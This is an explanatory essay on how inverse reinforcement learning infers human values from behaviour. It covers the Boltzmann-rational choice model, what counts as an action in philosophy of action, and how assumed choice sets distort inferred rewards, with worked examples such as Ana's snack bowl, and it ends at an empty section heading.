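# What counts as a human action when values are inferred from behaviour

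## How do machines infer values from behaviour, and what do they assume about actions?

Value inference means working out what a person wants or values from what they do. Economists have practised it since the mid-twentieth century, and computer scientists took it up around 2000 to give machines goals that nobody had managed to write down. A chess program needs only a score of one for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. No such score exists for scrambling an egg, so researchers watch people who can already do it and try to infer the score from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and describe what they take to be the largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by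 16 to 24 per cent.

Few people would dispute that a driver's action is steering, but people also twitch, buy, click, talk and vote, and together they produce prices and laws. Any method of inferring values has to treat some of this output as action, and therefore as evidence of what someone values, and set aside the rest. A method's action channel is the kind of output it treats as action.

Ana, an invented office worker, keeps a bowl of chocolate and fruit on her desk. When she is on the phone, she takes chocolate over fruit 8 times in 10. In her weekly shop, she buys fruit over chocolate 8 times in 10. She tells her doctor that she wants less sugar, and she votes for a sugar tax. Her choices at the desk and in the shop are evidence of revealed preferences, which an observer attributes to someone based on what they chose. Her remark to the doctor is a stated preference, which she reports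 in words. Which does Ana value more, chocolate or fruit?

### From actions to rewards

The main machine-learning method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

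IRL represents the world as a Markov decision process, a simplified model that moves in steps. A state *s* describes the situation at one step, such as Ana being on the phone with the bowl within reach. An action *a* is something she can do in that state. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) assigns each pair of state and action a number for how much the agent wants it. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes *a* in *s*. IRL uses observed pairs of states and actions, which are samples of the policy, to estimate R.

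Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated the observed actions as evidence in the ordinary probabilistic sense:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

P(R) is the credence given to a reward function before observing the behaviour. Each later factor is the probability that a person with that reward function would have done what this person did. A reward function therefore gains credibility in proportion to how probable it makes the observed actions.

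To fill in those factors, the designer needs a rule that leads from rewards to behaviour. If the rule is that people always take the best action, one slip is enough to give the true reward a probability of zero. Most work therefore allows for noise. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard version:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over every a′ in the list of actions A

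Here Q(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can expect from taking *a* now and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a single choice with no later consequences worth modelling, Q equals R. The coefficient β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. When β is near zero, its choices are nearly random, and when β is large, it almost always chooses the best action. An agent that follows this formula is called Boltzmann-rational.

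*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the formula from Daniel McFadden's work on consumer choice in the 1970s, through IRL, to a current technique for training language models on people's comparisons of answers. Rawat and Rust explain that the two disciplines interpret the noise differently. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, and the behaviour only looks random because the observer cannot see everything that influenced the choice. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, the person makes errors. The two times in ten that Ana took fruit at her desk were what she wanted just then in the first version and mistakes in the second, but the arithmetic is the same for a single choice like hers.

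That arithmetic is short. Dividing the probability of chocolate by the probability of fruit cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms leaves

ln [P(chocolate) / P(fruit)] = β × [R(chocolate) − R(fruit)]

With β set to 1, Ana's 8 in 10 at the desk gives ln 4, so chocolate is worth about 1.39 more to her than fruit. An observer can recover only this difference, because adding a hundred to both rewards would not change her behaviour. The size of the difference also depends on the noise model, since doubling β halves it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a related limit for people who are still finding out what they like. If an observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero, the observer can work out which action is best but cannot in general tell by how much. If the learner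 settles into Boltzmann-rational choice, an observer who has fixed the scale can also infer the sizes of the differences from how often the learner takes each action, including the worse ones.

To include the shop, we can compare two reward functions that start with equal credence. On one, chocolate is worth 1.39 more than fruit, and on the other, fruit is worth 1.39 more than chocolate. Ten picks at the desk favour the chocolate reward by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, and ten shopping trips favour the fruit reward by the same odds. The two sets of observations cancel when pooled, and a reward function on which Ana is indifferent beats either of the others by about 87 to 1. This describes her poorly, because she has a marked tendency in each place. The result also depends on how often she makes each choice. If Ana takes from the bowl ten times for every trip to the shop, the pooled record over ten weeks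 is 82 chocolates in 110, and she appears to prefer chocolate again only because she picks from the bowl more often than she shops.

A designer could fit both records by letting the reward depend on the state, with one value for chocolate during calls and another in the shop. But an assistant deciding what to put in the bowl would then have two answers and no basis for choosing between them. Alternatively, the designer could decide that an absent-minded reach during a phone call does not count as an action. That would leave only the shop record, which implies that Ana prefers fruit by 1.39.

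### The list of actions comes first

Someone has to make that decision before the Bayesian step can begin. Bajgar and colleagues describe the usual convention, in which IRL treats every element of the decision process as known except the reward and, possibly, the transition function. The list A is therefore assumed to be known. The formula above uses A in the numerator to identify what the person did, and in the denominator to cover everything the person might have done instead. The denominator also raises separate difficulties about choice sets.

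If the list of possible actions contains only "take chocolate" and "take fruit", Ana's remark to the doctor is not in the data at all. To include it, the designer has to add utterances to the list and supply a grounding, a rule that translates each utterance into outcomes whose reward the method can compare. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, writes in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that what people say and what they do both count as human behaviour. He suggests assuming that the two should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they do not. Writing in 2018, he knew of no work that tried to resolve conflicts between them.

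In practice, the actions counted are often just those the equipment records. In an AI Alignment Forum essay on the weak points of IRL, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an expert parking a car, where the actions are the signals to the steering wheel and brake. On a social network, they are clicks and scrolls. These choices are reasonable for many purposes, but they leave a lot out. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a log of online behaviour may show a student reading course notes but not the exam, the pass and the internship that followed.

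### Three ways to misread a person

The essay is mainly about misspecification, a mismatch between the model a researcher uses to interpret behaviour and the way the behaviour arose. Steinhardt and Evans single out three things about a person that a model can get wrong.

One assumption concerns what the person knows. For example, someone might walk to a café that has already closed. If a model assumes the person has full knowledge, a wish for coffee cannot explain the trip, so the model favours another explanation, such as a taste for walking.

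Another is the person's long-term plans. Someone spends 99 days on a dull task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy dull tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time, and a model that has the goal right but a few details wrong may do worse. The essay also reports a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. After six days of her waiting, an IRL model that assumes noisy optimality infers with near certainty that she cares less about finishing than about avoiding the tedium. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give disproportionate weight to immediate costs and pleasures, never reaches that confidence.

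The remaining assumptions are about the actions themselves. If a model includes an action that the person could not have taken, their failure to take it looks like a strong wish not to. When the data is video, a person or a machine must first recognise the actions in the frames. The essay introduces an example at this point, in which two co-pilots are flying a plane when someone attacks one of them, and he hits back by reflex. The question is whether the blow is evidence of what he values.

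If the pilot's blow is an action, the Bayesian step will raise the credibility of every reward function on which striking people is worthwhile. If it is not, the blow is just something that happened on the flight, like the turbulence. Philosophers and neuroscientists might ask what went on in the pilot's mind before his arm moved. An engineer is more likely to run the footage through an off-the-shelf action classifier, a program already trained to label what people in videos are doing. Suppose it outputs "hitting" and passes that label to the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm. Steinhardt and Evans object that this locks in contentious assumptions about the pilot's mental processes. The label settles whether a reflex expresses values, though nobody has argued for that answer. The IRL algorithm cannot correct it later, because it never observes the mental processes that connect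 rewards to actions.

Another of the essay's cases suggests that we can't rely much on the data to expose a bad classification of actions, even though one might expect a model with the wrong actions to predict badly.

 

Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many circumstances, but it may be false, because addiction predicts the same behaviour. Similarly, the pilot's hitting back could mean that he likes hitting attackers or that his arm moved before he could think.

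In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They studied the three most common rules for deriving behaviour from rewards: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a close relative that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. Their analysis also begins with fixed sets of states and actions. Within that framework, listing a reflex as an action is itself a misspecification, because the person's real behaviour in that state does not vary with the reward, whereas the modelled behaviour does.

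### Why settling the actions is not enough

Even if everyone agreed on the list of actions, and an observer knew exactly what Ana would do in every possible state, the observer could not determine her values from this alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function and a planner, the decision procedure that turns the reward function into a policy (what the person would do in each state). The planner contains all of the person's rationality, bias and error. The observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

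Three of their constructions fit any policy. In the first, the person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless of reward. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment. In the third, the person hates everything they do and is perfectly bad at getting what they want. Ana could therefore be an automaton, a flawless chooser or a flawless self-saboteur, and we could not find out which by observing more of her behaviour.

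Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair of planner and reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and their three constructions contain hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest. A believable account of Ana, with her distraction on the phone and her resolve in the shop, must also specify which of her choices are lapses, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward in that account adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot distinguish her values from their opposites either.

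This is worse than the ambiguity already familiar in IRL. Even when the agent is rational, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, but Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition functions can determine the reward up to a constant. When the planner is also unknown, more environments may not help. An assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want does help, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption because observation alone cannot supply it. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people constantly judge one another's aims and lapses and often agree. Most people would probably say that Ana's reaching into the bowl is weaker evidence of her values than what she puts in her shopping basket. To reach the same verdict, a machine needs a source for that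 judgement other than the record of what she ate and bought.

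## Which of the things a person's body does are actions?

Philosophers of action try to distinguish the things a person does from the things that merely happen in or to their body. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the problem its usual form when he asked what remains if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. An older answer is that a desire or an act of will remains, which makes the arm rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* traces this answer to writers such as Descartes, Hobbes and Hume. Later philosophers doubted or refined it, often because they wanted to know what people are responsible for. A designer deciding whether the pilot's reflex belongs in the data needs much the same distinction.

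### Reasons and descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. Someone who knocked a cup off the table because a face at the window made them jump can explain the accident, but they had no reason for doing it. "For no particular reason" still counts as an answer, but a person who says "I was not aware I was doing that" is rejecting the question.

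Whether someone can truthfully reject the question depends on how the questioner describes what they are doing. In Anscombe's example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house where the leaders of a state that is exterminating the Jews are living. Someone has poisoned the source. The man at the pump knows this, and knows that the poisoner hopes better people will take power. As he pumps, muscles contract in his arm and the pump happens to click out a rhythm. *Anscombe's Intention*, an online essay for students from God and the Good Life by Julia French, Paul Blaschko and Justin Christy, applies the question to several descriptions of what he is doing. If we ask why he is poisoning the household, he can say that he wants good men in power. If we ask why he is contracting those muscles or tapping out that rhythm, he will say he hadn't realised he was.

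Anscombe puts the descriptions to which the question applies in order. The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. Each later description gives his intention in doing the previous thing. An observer who wants to know his values has to follow this series some way, since the man presumably doesn't care about moving his arm for its own sake.

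In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers from 1963 onwards, Donald Davidson (2001) built a criterion of action on the same idea. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is at home. Davidson argues that the man has done one thing, which can be described in these four ways. The man's wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. By Davidson's criterion, a person is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under some description. Alerting the prowler is therefore the man's action, though not an intentional one, because it is the same event as flipping the switch.

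Someone who spills coffee on purpose is performing an action. If they mistake the coffee for tea and spill it on purpose, spilling the coffee is still their action, although they did not intend to spill coffee. But if somebody else jogs their hand and makes the coffee spill, they are not the agent.

On this view, whether an event is an action doesn't depend on how we describe it, but a reason explains it only under some descriptions. An action classifier could correctly count the flip of the switch as an action but label it "alerts prowler", which would lead us to infer wrongly that the man wanted to alert a prowler. Even with the right label, the want we infer may not be a value. Davidson counts passing urges as wants, and he imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never believes, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

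### One act or several

Philosophers also disagree about how many actions the man at the pump performs. Arthur Danto separated basic actions, such as moving a hand, from actions people perform by doing something else, such as moving a stone by pushing it. He treated these as distinct actions, with the basic one causing the other.

Joel Feinberg observed that we can describe an act narrowly or stretch the description, like an accordion, to include its effects. If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, we can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. According to *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner 2013), Feinberg allowed this only where the language has a verb for causing that effect. English has "kill" for causing a death but no verb for causing an accident by running a stop light. Davidson dropped the restriction and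 held that an agent causes whatever their actions cause. An action classifier reintroduces a similar restriction, because it can attribute to a person only the effects that its designers gave it labels for.

Davidson also rejected Danto's division of such cases into two acts. When a queen moves her hand to pour poison into the king's ear, she does something that causes his death, and doing that is killing him. Once her hand has moved, she has nothing left to do, even if the king takes a while to die. As Davidson put it, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He counts standing still, and even mental acts such as deciding, as bodily movements here.

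In *A Theory of Human Action*, Alvin Goldman instead took each description to pick out a separate act, so that the man at the pump performs a tree of acts in which moving his arm generates pumping and pumping generates poisoning. The course notes *Act individuation and basic acts* introduce one argument for this view, which uses Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their properties. Flipping the switch caused the light to come on, but it sounds wrong to say that turning on the light caused the light to come on, so the two seem to differ in a property and cannot be one act. Davidson's defenders can answer that only the wording is odd. They can also ask how Goldman's many acts are related, since flipping the switch doesn't cause the act of turning on the light either. Goldman tries to answer that question with his theory of generation.

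The disagreement makes fairly little difference to value inference as long as the designer doesn't count one flip of a switch as several pieces of evidence. Suppose a person who wants the room lit flips the switch with probability 0.8, and a person who doesn't flips it with probability 0.2. One flip then favours the hypothesis that the person wants the room lit by 4 to 1. If the designer treats "flipped the switch", "turned on the light" and "lit the room" as three independent observations, the same flip favours it by 64 to 1. Goldman's theory doesn't justify this, because acts in the same tree do not vary independently, so a designer who accepts the theory still has to enter the whole tree as one piece of evidence.

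### Reflexes, habits, tics, slips and omissions

Danto, Feinberg and Goldman tell a designer more about how to divide up behaviour than about which behaviour to leave out. Danto and Goldman assumed that people perform basic actions intentionally, so they largely follow Anscombe and Davidson on the hard cases.

Everyone excludes a plain reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient does not kick intentionally under any description. Anscombe also excludes reflexes, but not by defining the intentional in terms of the voluntary, which would be circular. She appeals instead to what people know without observing themselves. Someone who gets up to answer a knock knows in this way that they are opening the door, and why. As Speaks (2004) reads her in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, the patient does not know in this way that the tap made the leg move. Speaks objects that a person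 who falls over from dizziness may know without observation both that they are falling and why, so this test would count the fall as intentional. Anscombe's later formulation handles this case better. It requires an answer to "Why?" that mentions some past good or harm, interprets the action or mentions something in the future, and an answer that cites dizziness does none of these. On either theory, a system should discard the pilot's blow if it was a reflex, though the footage may not show whether it was.

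Only some habits are actions. Someone who locks the front door every night without thinking can usually say why, so a system should count this as an action. Someone who drums their fingers in a meeting may not notice until a colleague complains, in which case Anscombe's question does not apply. Ana's reach into the bowl could be either kind of habit. Davidson would not rule out an action just because the person is unaware of doing it. A man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without knowing that he is, as long as he knows what he is doing under some other description.

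Many people with tic disorders feel an urge building before a tic and can hold the tic back for a time. If they let it happen to get relief, the tic is intentional under the description "relieving the urge". On Davidson's criterion, a system should then count the tic as evidence that the person wanted relief, but not as evidence that they like the gesture or mean the word. If the tic comes without warning, both theories exclude it.

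It is harder to infer values from a slip than to decide whether the slip is an action. Davidson's example is a man who tells his companion "your bat is on hackwards" and offends him. The man may not have meant to produce those words, but he was intentionally saying something, so he counts as the agent of what came out. A system should keep the remark and connect it to a wish to say something about a hat, but to do that it must already have some idea of what he was trying to say. Anscombe compares a shopper's own list with the list that a detective makes while following him. If the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list. A system that infers values is in the detective's position, and its record can match the basket perfectly without showing that the shopper wanted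 butter.

An omission may leave nothing to record. Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions, so a hunger striker who sits still at noon is acting, while a colleague who has forgotten about lunch is not. A system that logs only movements discards both cases, and adding "does not eat" to its list of actions makes it keep both, so neither design separates the action from the lapse. Defaults raise the same problem, because people may leave them in place deliberately or never notice them.

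One of Davidson's later examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that it isn't safe to throw out everything that fails these tests. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Some philosophers respond that in a real action the want must keep guiding the movement after starting it. For an observer, though, the loosened grip is still evidence of what the climber wanted. It would be a mistake to treat it as a choice, because the Boltzmann formula would then imply that he probably preferred letting the other man fall to holding on, and he never decided that.

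### Choosing and deciding

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) gives two reasons why the act of choosing can matter in its own right. People may care about how they come to have something, including who chooses it. They may also have to choose before they have made up their minds, in which case the choice does not reflect a completed judgement.

His example of the last apple, from an earlier article, illustrates the first reason. A dinner guest wants an apple but declines the last one in the basket out of politeness. She would have taken one if there had been two. If the reward depends only on what she ends up with, the first choice implies that going without is better than having an apple, and the second implies the reverse. The conflict remains even if we allow for noise in her choices, because in the Boltzmann formula the odds of her taking a particular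 apple rather than going without depend only on the rewards of those two outcomes.

The main reply is to redescribe the options. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different options, and a guest who dislikes the first and enjoys the second has stable preferences. This works for the apple, but if we can redescribe options freely, we can make any behaviour look consistent, and observing it then doesn't rule out any preferences. We need some limit, such as counting two options as different only when a person could reasonably care about the difference. Setting that limit requires the designer to make a judgement about values before inferring any from behaviour.

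In *Options and the subjective ought*, Brian Hedden (2012) argues that a person's options are the decisions they are able to make. He describes a hiker, Jane, who reaches a fast creek with water up to mid-thigh. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be better than looking for an easier crossing or turning back, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, being swept away is worth −20 and turning back is worth 0. Fording the creek scores 10, because fording it means getting across by definition. Deciding to ford it scores −5 if she gives herself an even chance, so she turns back. An observer who listed "ford the creek" among her options would conclude that she didn't much want to reach the other side.

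Hedden sets three conditions on an option: the person must be able to do it, they must believe they can, and which options they have must depend only on their beliefs and desires. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the creek example refutes a definition that Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, two of Hedden's main targets, never held. Lewis defines a person's options as the most specific things they can make true at will.

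A more damaging reply uses a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt devised. In one such case, a second hiker has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires, but a hidden neuroscientist would step in to stop her if she were about to decide to turn back. The second hiker cannot make that decision, so by the first condition it is not one of her options. By the third condition, people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options, so it is not one of Jane's either. The same argument works for any decision, so nobody would ever have any options. The third condition seems to be the one to give up, because people must be able to take their options. What people can choose then depends partly on facts outside their minds, some of which an observer may know better than they do. Hedden's point about Jane still holds, though, and it makes inferring values from behaviour harder, because a camera records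 her turning back but not what she thought she was choosing between.

### Which description to use

Sen changes what an observer should infer by redescribing an apple as the last apple, and Hedden does so by redescribing crossing as deciding to cross. Theories of action also allow different descriptions to support different inferences, even when everyone agrees on the movement and the options. In Anscombe's variant of the pump example, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His arm moves as before, and "poisoning the household" is still a true description of what he does. But his pumping is now evidence that he wants to keep his job, whereas the first man's was evidence that he wanted the leaders dead. Anscombe also asks whether a man can settle what he intends merely by what he says about it, so his own account may not be decisive.

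Further observation might help. If the source ran clean the next day, a man who pumped for wages would presumably carry on, while a man who pumped to kill would no longer have a reason to. But a system can use this difference only if its designer has distinguished clean water from poisoned water. If it records only "pumps" and "rests", the man who wanted to kill will seem to have changed his preferences when he stops, and the man who wanted wages will seem to have liked pumping all along.

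## How does the assumed set of options change the values inferred?

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only in comparison with what else they could have done. Ana's reach for the chocolate suggests that she prefers it to fruit if there was fruit beside it, but not if the bowl held only chocolate. The options that an observer assumes she is choosing from are her choice set. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is a sum over these options, so an observer who gets them wrong can record and describe an action correctly and still infer the wrong values.

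### Options and their grounding

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of behaviour that a robot might learn from as a choice that roughly maximises reward. To interpret a piece of behaviour, the designer has to supply the choice set C and the grounding ψ, which here turns each option into a trajectory, a course of events that the reward function can score. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c:

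P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), summing over every c′ in C

If an option could lead to several trajectories, their average reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)).

Comparisons are the easy case. If a robot shows someone two routes across a room and asks which is better, the option set C contains those two routes, and the grounding maps each route to itself.

Suppose someone corrects a robot by pushing its arm aside as it carries coffee over a laptop. The set of options, C, contains every push they could have given at that moment. The robot cannot score a push directly, so the grounding converts it into a complete path. It shifts the path the arm was following by the amount of the push at the point of contact, and bends the rest smoothly while keeping both ends fixed. The robot then compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced. All of these paths end in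 the same place, so the push is no evidence of how much the person wants the coffee delivered.

When someone can switch a robot off, C contains two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the path the robot was about to follow. Pressing the button stands for the robot's path so far, followed by standing still for the remaining time. Suppose that standing still is worth 0 and β is 1. If the planned path would break a vase and is worth −3 to the person, they press the button with probability 0.95. If the path is useful and worth 1, they press it with probability 0.27. A press is therefore evidence that the path was bad, because it is about 3.5 times as likely in that case.

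When a person pushes a robot or switches it off, the designer has to guess what other options the person had, whereas a robot that asks for a comparison supplies the options itself. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess may lead to worse inferences, but they accept this risk because people can search through far more options than anyone could show them. The guess also matters for verbal instructions. A robot that never moves would comply with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would presumably have said so. The robot can infer that the person didn't want it to stay still only if "stay still" is on its list of things the person might have said.

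### Several answers about Ana

Ana takes chocolate 8 times in 10 at her desk and fruit 8 times in 10 in the shop. Suppose the fruit in both places is apples, pears, plums and bananas, which she likes equally and takes equally often. If fruit counts as one option, a Boltzmann model with β at 1 infers that she values chocolate 1.39 more than fruit at her desk and 1.39 less in the shop. If each kind of fruit counts as a separate option, the model infers that she values chocolate 2.77 more than each fruit at her desk and the same as each fruit in the shop.

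| Options the observer assumes | Observed choices | Reward of chocolate minus reward of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| At the desk: chocolate or fruit | Chocolate 80%, fruit 20% | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| At the desk: chocolate or any of four fruits | Chocolate 80%, each fruit 5% | ln 16 = 2.77 |
| At the desk: only the reach she made | The reach, every time | No update |
| In the shop: chocolate or fruit | Chocolate 20%, fruit 80% | −ln 4 = −1.39 |
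| In the shop: chocolate or any of four fruits | Each of the five 20% | 0 |

If the reach is the only option, the numerator and denominator of the formula are the same. The reach then has probability 1 under every reward function, so observing it doesn't change the credence in any of them. An observer can therefore express the view that Ana's reach was not a choice by treating it as the only option.

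Splitting the fruit option into four doubles the apparent preference for chocolate at the desk and removes the apparent preference for fruit in the shop. In general, dividing an option into k equally good ones lowers the inferred reward of each by ln k. With five kinds of fruit on the list, Ana would seem to prefer chocolate to any of them in the shop, although four fifths of what she buys there is fruit.

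The figures 1.39 and 2.77 do not conflict as long as the bowl stays the same, since one compares chocolate with fruit as a group and the other compares it with a single fruit. But they lead to different predictions if an assistant leaves only chocolate and apples in the bowl. On the figure of 2.77, Ana will take chocolate 16 times in 17, or 94 per cent of the time. If she was really deciding between chocolate and fruit, she will still take it 80 per cent of the time. The assistant could find out which is right by changing the bowl, but the original record fits both accounts equally well.

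### Red buses, blue buses and near-copies

Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, which gives nobody a reason to stop driving. If an analyst lists red and blue buses as separate options, each as good as driving, the Boltzmann formula assigns a third of the commuters to each option and predicts that a third of the drivers will switch. As with Sen's apples, the odds between two options depend only on their own rewards, so a new option takes the same proportion of choices from every other option, however closely it resembles one of them. Gerard Debreu raised the problem of duplicates in 1960.

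Robots run into it constantly, because a path across open floor has endless near-copies while a path through a narrow gap has few. In *LESS is More* (2020), Bobu, Scobee and colleagues propose dividing each option's weight by the number of options like it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′), summing over every trajectory ξ′ in the set

Here s measures how similar two trajectories are and falls towards zero as their features diverge. If Ana's four fruits count as fully alike and completely unlike chocolate, each fruit's weight is divided by 4. Her record at the desk then implies a gap of 1.39 whether the observer lists one fruit or four.

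Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online to test the formula and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. One group saw two equally short routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, along with a bad route through the middle, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same picture with two more good routes on the right, and 41 per cent went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicts 23 per cent for the second group, while the similarity-weighted formula predicts 47.5 per cent. The result differed statistically significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the weighted one, though a group of 37 is too small to rule out a modest effect of the extra routes.

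The weighted formula also recovered rewards better from simulated people who chose in the way it assumes, but the Boltzmann formula did better when they followed the Boltzmann formula. Results were mixed when twelve people guided a real robot arm through household tasks. The researchers filled the denominator with different random samples of alternative paths and compared how consistent each formula's answers were. From a single demonstration, the weighted formula was usually more consistent when the samples were small. From everyone's demonstrations pooled, the Boltzmann formula was more consistent, but nobody knows whether it was also more accurate.

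The remedy also requires the designer to decide what makes two options similar. Ana's apples and plums are near-copies if the relevant feature is sugar, but not if it is price or how messy they are to eat at a desk. The designer must make the same judgement about Sen's last apple.

Near-copies cause a related problem in training language models on people's comparisons of answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study the standard method, which fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons. If everyone shared the same reward function and followed the Boltzmann formula, near-copies would do little harm given enough comparisons. When tastes differ, the method ranks answers by how often they win on average, which depends on what else is in the set. Suppose people judge three descriptions of Paris, focused on art, romance and food. Art beats romance 60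 per cent of the time, romance beats food 80 per cent of the time, and art beats food 55 per cent of the time. Romance has the best average, at 60 per cent against 57.5 for art. Adding a near-copy of the art description lowers romance's average to 53 per cent. Art wins half its comparisons with the copy, so its average falls only to 55 per cent and it takes the lead.

Procaccia and colleagues produced a reversal of this kind, from romance to art, by adding near-copies to a set of descriptions written by a language model. They used the same model in place of human judges, and they do not claim to know how common the problem is in practice. They propose weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-copies then split one answer's weight, and in the Paris experiment the learned rewards hardly changed.

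### Options the person did not have

A shop sells a large, cheap packet of peanuts in plain packaging and a smaller, expensive one in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. An observer who assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce a study of what happens when the observer's list of options differs from the person's.

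If the person does something that isn't on the observer's list of options, the observer knows the list is wrong, and a robot could fall back on some safe behaviour. The study covers mistakes that leave no such sign. It classifies them by whether the observer's list has extra options, missing options, or both, and by whether the best option on either list was really open to the person. This gives five classes rather than six, because a list that only has options missing can't contain a best option that the person lacked.

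Freedman and colleagues tested each class in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares with lava on some of them. A simulated person has 35 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. Each move reduces the person's reward, and reaching the goal adds 2. The person shows a robot the best route in their choice set, and the robot infers how they feel about lava and long routes. For each class, the researchers generated six pairs of choice sets per grid. They measured regret, meaning how much less of the person's true reward the robot earned than it would have with the correct choice set.

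| The observer's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some extra, some missing | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.228 |
| Some extra, some missing | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The mean was 2.059 because a few mistakes led to very high regret, up to 24.7.

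Freedman and colleagues prove that the figures of 0.04 and −0.04 must be equal and opposite. Suppose a person would choose the same thing from either of two lists of options. The observer sees the same behaviour whichever list is real, so swapping the real list and the assumed list only reverses the sign of the regret. If both arrangements of each pair are equally likely, the average regret is zero. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover the peanut shopper, because she would have bought the cheaper packet if she had noticed it. The two arrangements may not be equally likely either, since designers may more often credit people with options they lack than overlook options they have.

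Inference goes badly wrong when the person picks the best of a bad set of options and that choice is the worst on the observer's list. In one run, the person could show only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot observing them had a list that left out the worse route and included several that were shorter and safer than the one it saw. It inferred that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, which was the opposite of what they wanted.

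The paper suggests that designers should err on the side of a long list, because the worst results came from lists with both extra and missing options. The evidence for this is thin. The average benefit of a long list in the favourable case was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 runs, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The paper's two most realistic examples also both involve lists that are too long. The observer of the peanut shopper includes a packet she never saw. In a further simulation, the person takes "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and so never considers a route that avoids the lava entirely but stops elsewhere. The robot assumes the person considered and rejected that route. This one extra option leads it to infer the person's wishes badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666.

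### Assuming too little

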